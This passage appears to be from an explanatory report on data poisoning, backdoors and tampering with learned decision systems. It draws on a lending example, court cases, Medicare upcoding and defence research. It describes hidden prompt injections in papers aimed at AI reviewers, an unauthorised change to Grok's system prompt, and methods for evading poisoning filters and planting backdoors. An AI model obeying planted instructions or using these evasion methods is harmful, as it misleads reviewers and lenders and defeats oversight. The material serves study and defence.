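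Poisoning shared training is much harder in a large production system. Suppose a phone company trains a keyboard model on a million phones and picks 500 at random for each round. An attacker who has taken over 1,000 phones controls 0.1% of the total, so on average one of them takes part every second round. If the server caps the size of each update, the attacker's average influence is a hundredth of that of the dishonest bank, which makes up a tenth of its group and takes part every time. Taking over even 1,000 phones is difficult, and an experiment that assumes the attacker controls a fifth of the members would make poisoning look much easier than it is in such a system.

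A group of banks is closer to the laboratory experiments, because it has so few members that one dishonest bank is a large share of the group. But each bank has signed a contract and can be sued, whereas the owner of a hijacked phone may not know that anything is wrong. Some federated systems encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their total. This protects customers' privacy but makes it harder to tell which bank sent a suspicious update, or to cap its size.

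### Sabotage by insiders at two Chinese companies

The best-known case of an insider interfering with model training took place at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in 2024. The company dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August. In October, it said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team, as Futurism reported. ByteDance added that he had not affected its commercial products or large language models.

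ByteDance then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan and a public apology, and a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the suit, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance alleged he had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources.

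The court found that Tian had broken his contract. It ordered him to forfeit all his wages and pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had asked for, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*.

Tian's actions and the scale of the damage are still in dispute. Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's project to free computing power for other researchers, which is a milder account than secretly altering code. Either version could be a breach of contract. Rumours on Chinese social media put the loss at millions of dollars and the number of graphics processors involved at more than 8,000, but ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. The company had a reason to play down the damage in public, but its lawsuit gave it a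 reason to overstate it.

A second case led to a prison sentence. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) relays an account by China's top prosecutors of an engineer, surnamed Wang, at a Beijing technology company. In September 2024, he used his old password to log in to a group of servers that his department had stopped using, and entered a command to delete another department's files. It ran for 17 hours before anyone noticed. By then it had erased 89 terabytes, including training material and models for making games, and the company's model training had stopped.

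Wang said he had thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors found that he had promised to let an acquaintance use the company's computers, and concluded that he was making room for the acquaintance's model. In March 2026, a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, and a higher court rejected his appeal.

In both cases, an insider reportedly wanted computing power, and neither man is known to have tried to change what a model would decide. The cases show that ordinary employees can have enough access to disrupt training, and that permissions may remain active after they should have ended. Deleted files and interrupted projects attract attention. If an employee instead altered the loss computation to favour a broker, training would run normally and accuracy would barely change, so such cases are much less likely to reach court.

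## Tampering with inputs, settings and rules after deployment

A broker who can't reach the lender's archive, training code or contractor can wait until the model is in use. Each decision then depends on the data entered and on what the lender does with the resulting score. Someone can tamper with either one without changing the trained model. The broker could overstate a client's income so that the model compares the client with safer borrowers, or an employee could keep the group's 20% score and change the rule that turns it into a refusal.

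### When it pays to change an entry

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat the applicant's side as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. A second player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change some features before Jury applies it. Changing the true features *x* to other features *y* costs *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a rejected Contestant gains 2 by getting accepted, and moves to the cheapest acceptable *y* if

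*c*(*x*, *y*) < 2.

Otherwise, Contestant leaves the features unchanged. Jury wants its decisions about the altered features to match the correct decisions for the original ones. Because Jury moves first, it should choose the rule that will work best once everyone has responded to it.

Suppose a lender wants to accept only applicants with more than $3,000 of their own savings. Approval is worth $100 to an applicant, and a friend charges $5 per $100 to top up a bank balance for a day, so applicants will pay to inflate their balances by up to $2,000. If the lender requires a balance above $3,000, anyone with more than $1,000 can pass. If it requires at least $5,000, only applicants with more than $3,000 of their own will find it worth paying for any shortfall, so the lender again accepts the applicants it wants.

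The stricter rule harms honest applicants, though. Someone with $4,000 qualifies but is turned down unless they spend $50 to look richer.

The lender could find this rule easily because the cost has a simple form, *c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}, where one term depends only on the starting point *x* and the other only on the destination *y*. For such costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that gets as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. With arbitrary costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a common assumption in computer science, no fast method can always find even a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

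In practice, a rough idea of how hard it is to make each change may be enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador. Some changes are hard for spammers to make. For example, they can't remove the link to a malicious site without defeating the purpose of the message. The method did better than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumptions about how hard changes were to make were partly wrong.

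### Faking a feature and improving it

The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school selected pupils this way, parents would soon buy books without reading them. Hardt and colleagues use this example to show how a good predictor can stop working once people know about it. However, their model treats every change as gaming, because it judges the decision-maker's choices by applicants' original features. It therefore treats a borrower who pays off a debt after reading the lender's rule the same as one who hides the debt.

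In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg define gaming an algorithm as changing what it measures without changing the quality it is meant to estimate. They argue that gaming does harm only if the measure is loosely tied to that quality, people can easily alter it, and the alteration leads to a wrong decision. Paying off a debt isn't gaming, because it changes the borrower's real ability to repay, and the lender should welcome it. A creditworthy applicant who adjusts a form to get past a mistake in the model may even make the decision more accurate.

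They conclude that organisations exaggerate the danger of gaming when justifying secrecy. The US tax authority, for example, conceals its formula for choosing whom to audit and the scores it gives taxpayers. Most people can't alter their records directly and would have to change their behaviour, which is often expensive. A complicated model also makes it hard to work out which change would help. The model's owner can choose measures that are harder to game, but may find secrecy cheaper. Hardt and colleagues add that secrecy is unreliable, since details leak and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions.

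This argument works best for individuals. A broker who fills in forms for hundreds of clients, or a company that supplies the official record, can change a feature by typing a different value.

### Insurers that supply the data for their own payments

Medicare is the US public health insurance scheme, mainly for older people. In one part of it, Medicare Advantage, private insurers run the plans and the government pays them a fixed amount for each member. The amount is higher for members who are likely to need expensive care, which the government judges from diagnoses that the insurers submit.

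The calculation combines a learned model with written rules. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, uses the spending of patients in traditional Medicare to estimate a weight for each diagnosis. A member's weights add up to a raw score, and the payment is

base rate × (raw score ÷ 1.067) × (1 − 0.059).

Dividing by 1.067 keeps the average score at 1. The 5.9% cut is a legal minimum, meant to offset insurers' habit of recording more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do. CMS doesn't use insurers' diagnoses to estimate the weights, so extra codes change the model's inputs but can't poison the model.

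*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the US health policy organisation KFF, gives the example of a plan with a base rate of $12,000 that receives $10,943 for a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. The insurer then reviews his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which adds 0.186 to his raw score and raises the payment by 18%, to $12,911. The diagnosis may well be correct, and the insurer gets the money whether or not anyone treats the condition. According to KFF, reviews of this kind increase payments for one member in six.

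In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) estimated that members of private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) found a gap of about 18% for 2021, when the average score was 1.26 in private plans and 1.07 in a comparable group.

The most recent official figures are lower, partly because CMS has phased in a new version of the model that gives less weight to diagnoses the insurers record unusually often. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that coding will make scores about 10% higher in 2026, or about 4% after the legally required cut. It puts the extra cost at $22 billion of the $76 billion by which payments exceed what traditional Medicare would spend on the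 same people. Most of the rest arises because the plans attract members who cost less than their scores predict.

The insurers dispute these estimates. AHIP, their trade association, argues in *CMS effectively rebuts MedPAC estimates on coding intensity in Medicare* (2025) that CMS rejected the commission's view by keeping the cut at 5.9%. But CMS has never gone above the legal minimum, as MedPAC points out, so another year at the minimum is weak evidence about the size of the problem. Buck (2026) makes a better argument in *Before You Read MedPAC's March Report*, a memo from an advocacy group for the private plans. She cites an analysis by CMS officials that puts the excess at 1.5% to 2%, compared with the commission's earlier estimate of 10%.

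KFF explains that CMS estimated what the excess would have been in 2022 under the new model, whereas the 10% came from the old one. The fairer comparison is between 2% in 2022 and 4% in 2026, and both could be right because insurers have tended to record more diagnoses each year. Both estimates show some excess remaining after the cut.

It is unknown how much of the gap comes from dishonesty. MedPAC lists both fuller record-keeping and fraud among the causes and says that the available data are often not enough to tell them apart. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to record every condition, so some of the gap consists of true diagnoses they leave out.

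Legal cases provide better evidence of intent. The Villages Health, a group of clinics in Florida, received a share of what insurers were paid for its patients. WUSF's *The Villages Health's $541 million settlement highlights the cost of 'upcoding'* (2026) reports that the group added diagnoses to patients' files months after their visits, including some that the treating doctors never approved. According to National Law Review's *The Villages Health System $541.5 Million Settlement*, the group itself disclosed the invalid codes to the government.

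National Law Review's *Four Is A Trend* describes a subtler method, in a case where a national insurer paid $117.7 million to settle allegations that its reviewers added any diagnosis they found support for but left unsupported ones in place. Adding missing codes without removing unsupported ones inflates the total even if every added code is correct. The article also describes Complete Health, which settled claims that its coders put suggested diagnoses into patients' records before appointments and pressured doctors to accept them. Practice Fusion's pain alert influenced doctors in much the same way.

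Official audits also find unsupported codes. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, reports on audits that put two plans' overpayments at almost $180 million over two years.

From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses that insurers add from record reviews but can't link to a medical visit. These made up only a third of the diagnoses that reviews added in 2022, and KFF notes that the rule could save less than CMS estimates if insurers try harder to find matching visits. The uniform 5.9% cut costs careful insurers money and still leaves aggressive ones with a profit. About 16% of members belong to plans whose extra coding in 2024 was below the level the cut assumes, while eight insurers' scores were more than 20% above traditional Medicare's.

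### Wigs, masks and blurred web pages

Some people attack a learned model's inputs more directly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several US states screened claims for unemployment benefits using ID.me, a company that checks identities by comparing faces. Vassilev and colleagues report that the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes, which are computer-generated likenesses. The figure covers only attempts the company noticed, so it doesn't measure how many succeeded. Federal prosecutors said in 2022 that at least one later scheme had succeeded, in which a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences verified in a $2.5 million fraud.

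The commercial detector of fraudulent web pages combines several learned models and passes doubtful cases to human analysts. Its attackers mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. Researchers examined 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 that someone had altered to evade it. Pages that evaded the models completely would not have been marked as uncertain, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often evasion works.

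Defences against evasion have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies that defeated ten methods of detecting altered inputs and thirteen other defences. They regard three approaches as more resilient:

- Adversarial training adds altered examples with correct labels to the training data. It takes a lot of computing and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary cases.
- Randomised smoothing, the averaging over noisy copies that can also neutralise some backdoors, comes with a proof that small enough changes can't alter the result.
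- Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's decision will hold for a whole range of inputs, but it is too slow for large networks.

All of these defences suit images better than loan forms. An attacker can change thousands of pixels without anyone noticing, whereas a form has few entries, and they have to be consistent with one another. If a broker doubles a client's stated income, the change is far too large for smoothing to cover. The model would be right to lower the risk score if the figure were true, so asking for a payslip is a better defence.

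### Instructions hidden in a submission

When the system is a language model, an applicant can also put instructions in the document under review. In July 2025, journalists found research papers containing hidden messages to AI reviewers, typically telling them to give only a positive review. The messages were in white or very small type, which a human reader would miss but text-extraction software would pick up. The attack did not change the trained models used for reviewing.

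Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the submitted document as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. Unlike an article planted for an assistant to retrieve, or a note left in its memory, the message affects only the decision about the paper that contains it. A job applicant could do the same with a CV.

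At least one of the researchers defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by letting AI do their work. But a trap would only need an instruction that exposes the reviewer, such as a request to include an odd phrase, while an instruction to praise the paper also benefits the person who wrote it. Finding such messages doesn't prove that any paper got a better review, since many reviewers don't use AI and a model may ignore the instruction.

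Anyone who looks for hidden text can easily find it by selecting the whole page. A checker could also give the model only the text that is visible on the printed page. Neither measure would stop an applicant from visibly writing an instruction to assess them favorably and hoping that no human reads the document.

### Moving the threshold or making an exception

An insider who can change settings can get loans approved without feeding the model false data. The lender refuses any loan with a score of 12% or more, and the broker's group scores 20%. Raising the limit to 21% approves the whole group, but also every other group that scores between 12% and 21%.

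Suppose that 1,000 of every 10,000 applications fall in that range, including 50 from the broker's group, and that 16% of the 1,000 will default. The new limit then produces 160 defaults and 840 repaid loans. Each default cancels the profit on about 7.3 repaid loans, as before, so the lender's net loss equals the profit on about 333 repaid loans. Its approval rate also rises by ten percentage points, which a manager would notice.

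An exception that applies the 21% limit only to the broker's group adds 50 loans, ten of which default. The lender loses the profit on about 33 loans, a tenth as much, and its approval rate rises by half a percentage point. The exception might be a single line in a table of business rules, next to legitimate exceptions for existing customers or government-backed loans. It could have a harmless label, such as "pilot programme for a new market".

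The wider change is easier to defend than an exception for one group. A manager can present a higher limit as a decision to take more risk, and because it helps many groups, nothing connects it to the broker. An exception requires a reason to treat this group differently, and an investigator who finds it will see that few people benefit.

Validating the model will miss both changes because the scores remain correct. The model predicts that 20% of the group will default, and 20% do. The evidence is the mismatch between scores and decisions, which would agree in a poisoned system. Anyone who lists approved applications with scores above 12% will find the broker's clients.

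### A detention tool and a chatbot's instructions

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to detain people it has arrested. The program uses written rules rather than a learned model. It assigns points for factors such as criminal history and community ties, rates the risk that a person will flee or endanger the public, and makes a recommendation to an officer. In 2017, the agency changed the program so that it could no longer recommend release. Press reports revealed the change the following year.

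The tool could still rate a person as low risk, but that rating could no longer lead to the recommendation it once did. Officers could still decide otherwise, although an officer who releases a detainee without the program's support takes more of the responsibility if things go wrong. The agency had authority over the tool and was following a government policy of detaining more people, so this was not corruption in the sense of private gain. But the program still looked like an individual assessment of risk after the agency had removed one of its main outcomes. An official order to detain everyone would have been easier for lawyers and the public to recognise and challenge.

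Developers usually steer a chatbot with a system prompt, written instructions that the software places before each conversation. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, telling Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's process for reviewing such changes. It promised to publish the prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers around the clock.

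xAI did not publicly name the person or explain the motive, and outsiders had no way to check its account. The change came to light quickly because the answers were so out of place. An instruction to speak well of one company when users asked about its industry would have fitted the conversation and could have lasted much longer. Publishing the prompt helps only if the published version is the one in use.

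### Speed, reversal and traces

Changes to inputs and settings take effect faster than poisoning and are usually easier to undo. The table shows how each would work in a typical system.

| Change | Takes effect | To reverse it | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entry or hidden instruction | In the next decision on that case | Correct the document and decide again | The submitted document, compared with independent records |
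| New threshold | At once, for everyone between the old and new limits | Restore the old number | The approval rate and the history of settings |
| Exception for one group | At once, for that group | Delete the rule | Approved cases whose scores are above the general limit |
| New instructions to a chatbot | At once, in every conversation | Restore the old text | Earlier versions of the text, and unusual answers |
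| Poisoned training records | After the next retraining | Find the records, remove them and retrain | The archive, if anyone can tell false records from true ones |

Easy reversal also helps the person who tampers. An employee could raise the limit at noon, let ten of the broker's applications through and restore it at one o'clock. If the software keeps no history of its settings, an auditor will find the correct number the next day. The ten approvals would still be on file with scores of 20%, but only if the lender stores each score with the decision. Someone who poisons the archive can't remove the evidence this way, because the false records must be in the archive whenever the lender retrains the model.

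Restoring a setting doesn't undo the decisions made under it. By then, the lender has paid out the loans and the detainee has spent months in custody.

Retraining affects the two routes differently. If the lender makes an exception for the broker's group, the new loans produce accurate labels, and after 24 months the archive will contain new evidence that a fifth of these borrowers default. False inputs do lasting damage because the applications later become training records. If many of the broker's clients claim high incomes and then default, the next model will treat a high stated income as a weaker sign of safety, and honest applicants with high incomes will get worse scores.

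## Filtering poisoned data and training models to withstand it

Suppose the broker's 34 forged loans are already in the archive when the lender prepares to retrain its model. The lender can try to remove them before training, use a training method that limits their effect, or inspect and repair the finished model. None of these defences would reveal a changed target variable or threshold.

### Removing suspicious records before training

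Most filters remove outliers, which are records that look unlike the rest. The reasoning is that a false record has to differ from the genuine ones, or it would hardly change what the model learns. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters. Each one gives every record a score for how odd it looks, then discards the oddest 5% in each class (in lending, the classes would be repaid loans and defaults). They measure oddness in different ways:

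- the distance from the average record of the same class
- the same distance, counting only the features that separate the two class averages
- the distance from the record's fifth-closest neighbour
- how badly the archive's main patterns of variation describe the record
- the error that a model trained on the whole archive makes on the record.

These filters stopped every older attack that Koh and colleagues tried, because the attacks' designers had not taken filtering into account. But when there is little or no poison, the filters discard mostly genuine data. Each filter would discard about 500 loans from the lender's archive, at most 34 of them false. The genuine ones would probably come mostly from unusual borrowers, about whom the lender already knows least.

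Another approach is to reject records that lower accuracy. The program trains the model with and without each record, compares the two versions on a small validation sample, and drops the record if including it makes the predictions noticeably worse. This had some success with spam filters, where a single malicious email could contain every word in the dictionary. Jagielski and colleagues tested it in 2018 on models that predict numbers and reported that it doesn't work when each record has only a small effect. In one of their comparisons, it left the error 18% higher than no defence. The broker's first forged loan would also have a small effect, lowering the group's score only from 20% to 19.6%.

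### Poison that passes the filters

Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to evade these filters. To get past the neighbour filter, the attacker places several false records very close together, so that each has close neighbours. Clustering also helps the attacker evade the filter based on errors, because fitting a tight cluster reduces the model's total error more than fitting one isolated record does.

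It doesn't help against filters that measure distance from a class average, because a few false records can barely move the average. To get past these filters, the attacker restricts the two-level optimisation to records that would pass, and it picks the most damaging of them.

Clustering the poisoned records weakens the attack very little. For support vector machines and for logistic regression, a common method in credit scoring, Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker can get the same effect with copies of only two distinct records, one in each class. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and have a simple shape. Deleting exact duplicates would not stop the attack, because the attacker can add small random differences to the copies.

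With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test cases and the training procedure, which is more than most brokers would know. The filters for poisoned data also ran without human help, and a person might have noticed that some of the false "emails" could not be real sentences.

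The broker's forgeries would need much less calculation. They describe plausible borrowers from a real group and lie close to one another and to the group's 40 genuine repaid loans. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) likewise warns that filters are easy to defeat if they assume poison lies far from clean data.

### Training on the records that fit best

Instead of filtering once, the lender can separate good records from bad ones while it trains the model. Jagielski and colleagues proposed a method called TRIM for doing this in linear regression:

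1. Estimate how many records are false, and fit the model to a random selection that leaves out that many.
2. Measure the model's error on every record in the archive.
3. Keep the records with the smallest errors, again leaving out the estimated number of false ones, and refit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total error stops changing.

The repetition matters because a false record that distorts the first fit may look normal at first, then stand out as the model improves. TRIM requires genuine records to outnumber false ones. If the attacker adds *εn* false records to *n* genuine ones, the best possible selection gives an ordinary linear model whose mean squared error, on at least a share 1 − *ε* of the genuine records, is no more than

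1/(1 − *ε*)

times that of a model trained on clean data. With *ε* at 0.2, the error can rise by at most a quarter. TRIM may settle on a worse selection than the best one, but in tests on warfarin doses, house prices and Lending Club loans it kept the error within 1% of the clean model's. An older method, which gives less weight to large errors, made the error on house prices more than three times as large as no defence did.

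In those tests, TRIM was given the exact number of false records. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, point out that a real defender doesn't know this number, or even whether there has been an attack. They added 4% poison to the same three datasets and gave TRIM estimates between 0% and 10%. Error increased both when the estimate was too low, which left poison in the data, and when it was too high, which made TRIM discard useful records. Their own version searches for the right share, and they report that it worked well on 26 datasets.

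The attacker's share of the data can be too small to estimate easily. The warfarin dataset had 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of it on average. Müller and colleagues found that 2% poisoned data raised the typical dosing error by 29%.

A worse problem for the lender is that TRIM selects records by how well they fit, and genuine defaults fit badly. After the broker's forgery, the group's score is 11.9%, so the squared error is 0.014 for a repaid loan, forged or genuine, and 0.776 for a genuine default. If the lender applied TRIM to this group alone, using the correct count of 34 forged loans out of 84, TRIM would discard all ten genuine defaults and 24 repaid loans, and the score would fall to zero.

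Jagielski and colleagues saw the same thing in their 2020 work on subpopulation poisoning. In an artificial dataset of three groups with 20 records each, they aimed 30 false records at one group. TRIM misidentified the group's real records as the attack and made the damage worse. On face pictures, where TRIM was again given the exact number of false records, the outcome depended on the group. The attack raised one group's error rate by 48 percentage points, and TRIM removed all of this damage. In another group, the error rate rose by 24 points without TRIM and 26 with it.

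### Certificates from many small models

A certified defence comes with a proof that a particular decision can't change if no more than a stated number of records are poisoned. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such proofs by splitting the training data into batches, using a number computed from each record's contents to choose its batch. They train a separate model on each batch, and the models vote on every new case.

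Each record is assigned to a batch based only on the record's contents, so adding or removing one record affects only one batch and can change at most one vote. The training program also has to sort the records and fix its random numbers, so that votes don't change for other reasons.

Each vote that switches from the winning decision to its rival reduces the margin by two. If the winner has *v*₁ votes and the rival has *v*₂, the decision is safe against

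(*v*₁ − *v*₂)/2

inserted or removed records, rounded down. If a tie would go to the rival, *v*₂ counts as one higher. Suppose 60 models vote 41 to 19 to refuse an applicant. Eleven poisoned records could at worst produce a 30–30 tie, so the certificate is 11 if the lender refuses in a tie and 10 if it approves. An altered record counts as two, a removal and an insertion, so a certificate of 11 covers only five alterations.

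The broker planned to insert 34 loans, far more than the certificate covers. Even a unanimous vote of 60 models would certify only 30, so the lender would need at least 68 models, all in agreement. An attack that exceeds the certificate can still fail, because the forged loans would have to land in the right batches and change the votes there.

Splitting the archive causes a problem for the small group even without poisoned data. Each of the 60 models would learn from about 167 loans, and most would get one loan from the group or none. The group's ten genuine defaults could appear in at most ten batches. With the simple lookup model, most of the models trained on any of the group's loans would therefore have only repaid ones, and would vote to approve. A realistic model that learns from similar borrowers should do better, but a certificate guarantees only that a decision is stable, not that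 it is correct.

The table shows how accuracy fell as Levine and Feizi used more models. The last column gives the number of inserted or removed records at which half of the test pictures were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Pictures | Models | Accuracy without poison | Certified number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
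| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.5% | not applicable |

Using more models allows larger margins, but each model learns from fewer records. Digits are easy enough to classify that the vote makes up for this. With 3,000 models, each was right only about half the time, yet the vote was right 93% of the time. On the harder pictures, the models became so inaccurate that the certificates shrank too. Credit records are probably closer to the harder pictures, because even a good model often can't tell who will default.

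*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger certified guarantees by using each record to train several models. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantees also cover backdoors, provided the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is true, voting methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use models that need as few training records as possible.

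### Adding noise to labels and to training

The collections clerk can change labels but not application forms, and a defence can exploit that restriction. Levine and Feizi describe a method by Rosenfeld and colleagues that applies randomised smoothing to labels. In principle, the lender makes many copies of the archive, flips each label with a fixed probability, trains a model on each copy and uses the models' most common answer. A few deliberate flips make little difference among so many random ones. For linear models, the lender can calculate the result without training a model on every copy.

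The noise also hides genuine information. On handwritten digits, the method was less than 60% accurate and could not certify most pictures against even 200 flipped labels. Levine and Feizi's own defence against label flips divides only the labels among its models, and lets every model learn from the whole archive's unlabelled contents. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 models, it was 89% accurate and certified half of the pictures against 392 flips. The general version could do so against at most nine insertions or removals.

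A lender should expect less from it than these figures suggest. A model can learn a lot from unlabelled pictures because a picture of a horse shows what its label should be, but an application form doesn't show whether the borrower later repaid.

Differential privacy, a method for protecting the people in a dataset, also limits the influence of each training record. The program adds noise so that changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most *eᶜ*, where *c* is a privacy setting. As Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) note in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, the guarantee extends to several records but weakens as their number grows. For *m* records, the limit is

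*e*ᵐᶜ.

Suppose an applicant from the small group has a 1% chance of approval under the unpoisoned archive. With *c* at 0.01, the broker's 34 loans could raise this to at most 1.4%. With *c* at 0.1, the limit is about 30%, which is little protection. A smaller *c* requires more noise, and noise that hides 34 forged repayments will also hide most of what the model could learn from the group's 50 genuine loans.

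### Looking for a backdoor in the trained model

A backdoor leaves ordinary decisions unchanged, so defenders look for signs of the trigger. In trigger reconstruction, a program takes some clean inputs and searches for the smallest change that pushes them all towards a particular decision. It repeats this for every possible decision. If one decision needs an unusually small change, that change may be the trigger. *Delta-Influence* (2024), a paper on repairing poisoned models, notes that such defences often need clean data.

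The search relies on one small, fixed pattern working on many inputs. If the trigger varies from case to case, no single small change will work on every input, and the search may find nothing unusual. The signature backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed is an extreme example, because every application needs its own signature. Natural triggers, such as a reflection of light in a photograph, can also be hard to recognise as triggers.

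A loan model has only two decisions to compare, approval and refusal, so it is hard to say what counts as an unusually small change. Some small changes should alter the decision anyway, such as a slightly higher income for a borrower near the threshold.

Another method examines a neural network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The lender takes all the records that share a label and sorts their activations into clusters. If the network classifies genuine repaid loans by the borrowers' finances and poisoned ones by the trigger, the poisoned loans should form a small, separate cluster. A related method, called spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes the records that lie furthest along it.

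Jagielski and colleagues tried clustering and spectral signatures against subpopulation poisoning, which uses no trigger. On face pictures, clustering found all the false records but removed 25.7% of the training set to do so. The attack had raised the target group's error rate by 22 percentage points, and the increase was still 19 points after clustering and 29 after spectral signatures. On film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the training set but only 13.3% of the false records, slightly worse than removing reviews at random.

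Varied triggers should cause a similar problem, because they can spread the poisoned records over several clusters, each of which may look like a natural subgroup. Records of repaid loans already differ for innocent reasons, since the borrowers include students, pensioners and shopkeepers.

### Repairing a poisoned model

If the lender discovers a suspicious approval, it can try to trace the decision back to the records behind it. *Delta-Influence* does this with influence functions, which estimate how a decision would change if a given record counted for slightly less in training. In the lookup model, removing any one of the group's 74 repaid loans raises its score from 11.9% to 12.05%, while removing a loan from another group doesn't change the score. The search therefore narrows 10,034 records to 74, few enough for staff to check against the payment ledger. The search can't distinguish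 the 34 forged loans from the 40 genuine ones because they all have the same influence. Jagielski and colleagues cite evidence that these estimates are unreliable for large neural networks.

Once the lender has a list of false records, it can delete them and retrain. Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that this fails if enough poison remains unidentified, because the new model will learn the trigger again. How many false records the lender can miss depends on the attack. If staff find 30 of the 34 forged loans, the group's score returns to 18.5% and the lender refuses its members again. But if the broker planted a backdoor with five repaid loans that share a secret combination of entries, and staff find only four, the lookup model will still score that combination at zero because of the fifth.

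Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of selected records from an existing model, which they call machine unlearning. Most of these methods are for privacy requests, where the company knows exactly which records to remove. When data has been poisoned, the company usually doesn't know exactly which records are bad, as Pawelczyk and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Schoepf and Foster designed a method for when the defender has found only some of the poisoned records. It reduced the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

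Unlearning methods give uneven results even when the defender has found all the poison. *MUBox* (2025) compared them on networks trained with flipped labels or backdoors, and gave each method the list of poisoned records. Success varied widely with the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 flipped labels but not when removing 5,000. A lender that can retrain on checked records should probably do that instead of relying on unlearning. Deep Partition Aggregation reduces the retraining needed, because deleting a record affects only the model trained on its batch.

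Attackers can target unlearning itself. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit data chosen to slow down the unlearning program and later ask the company to delete that data. The attack wastes the company's computing power even if no decision changes.

### How much protection is possible

Some limits apply to every training method. Chornomaz and colleagues explain one using coin tosses. A program has to guess the result of a toss from a record of past tosses, but an attacker who knows the answer can change some of the record before the program sees it.

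Suppose the record contains 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and the attacker can change 1% of them. The number of heads will usually be within 100 of 5,000. If the program always guesses whichever side came up more often, the attacker can nearly always tip the majority the wrong way, and the program will be wrong almost every time. Hanneke and colleagues had already proved that any program without randomness has this weakness. This is consistent with Levine and Feizi's certificates, because with tosses this evenly split the vote would be close and the certificate near zero.

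The program can protect itself by guessing at random, with a probability of heads that rises gradually with the number of heads in the record. Changing 1% of the tosses then shifts the probability only slightly. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that, for the best possible method, the extra error in the worst case is roughly

√(*dη*),

where *η* is the share of records that the attacker can change, and *d* measures how many separate patterns the model can learn. The formula leaves out constants and some slowly growing factors.

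For one coin and a 1% share, the limit is an extra error of about 10 percentage points. Cutting the attacker's share to 0.01% reduces this only to about one point. Collecting more data doesn't remove the error if the attacker's share stays the same. The limit is lower, roughly *dη*, when outcomes follow an exact rule that the model can learn, but loan defaults don't follow such a rule.

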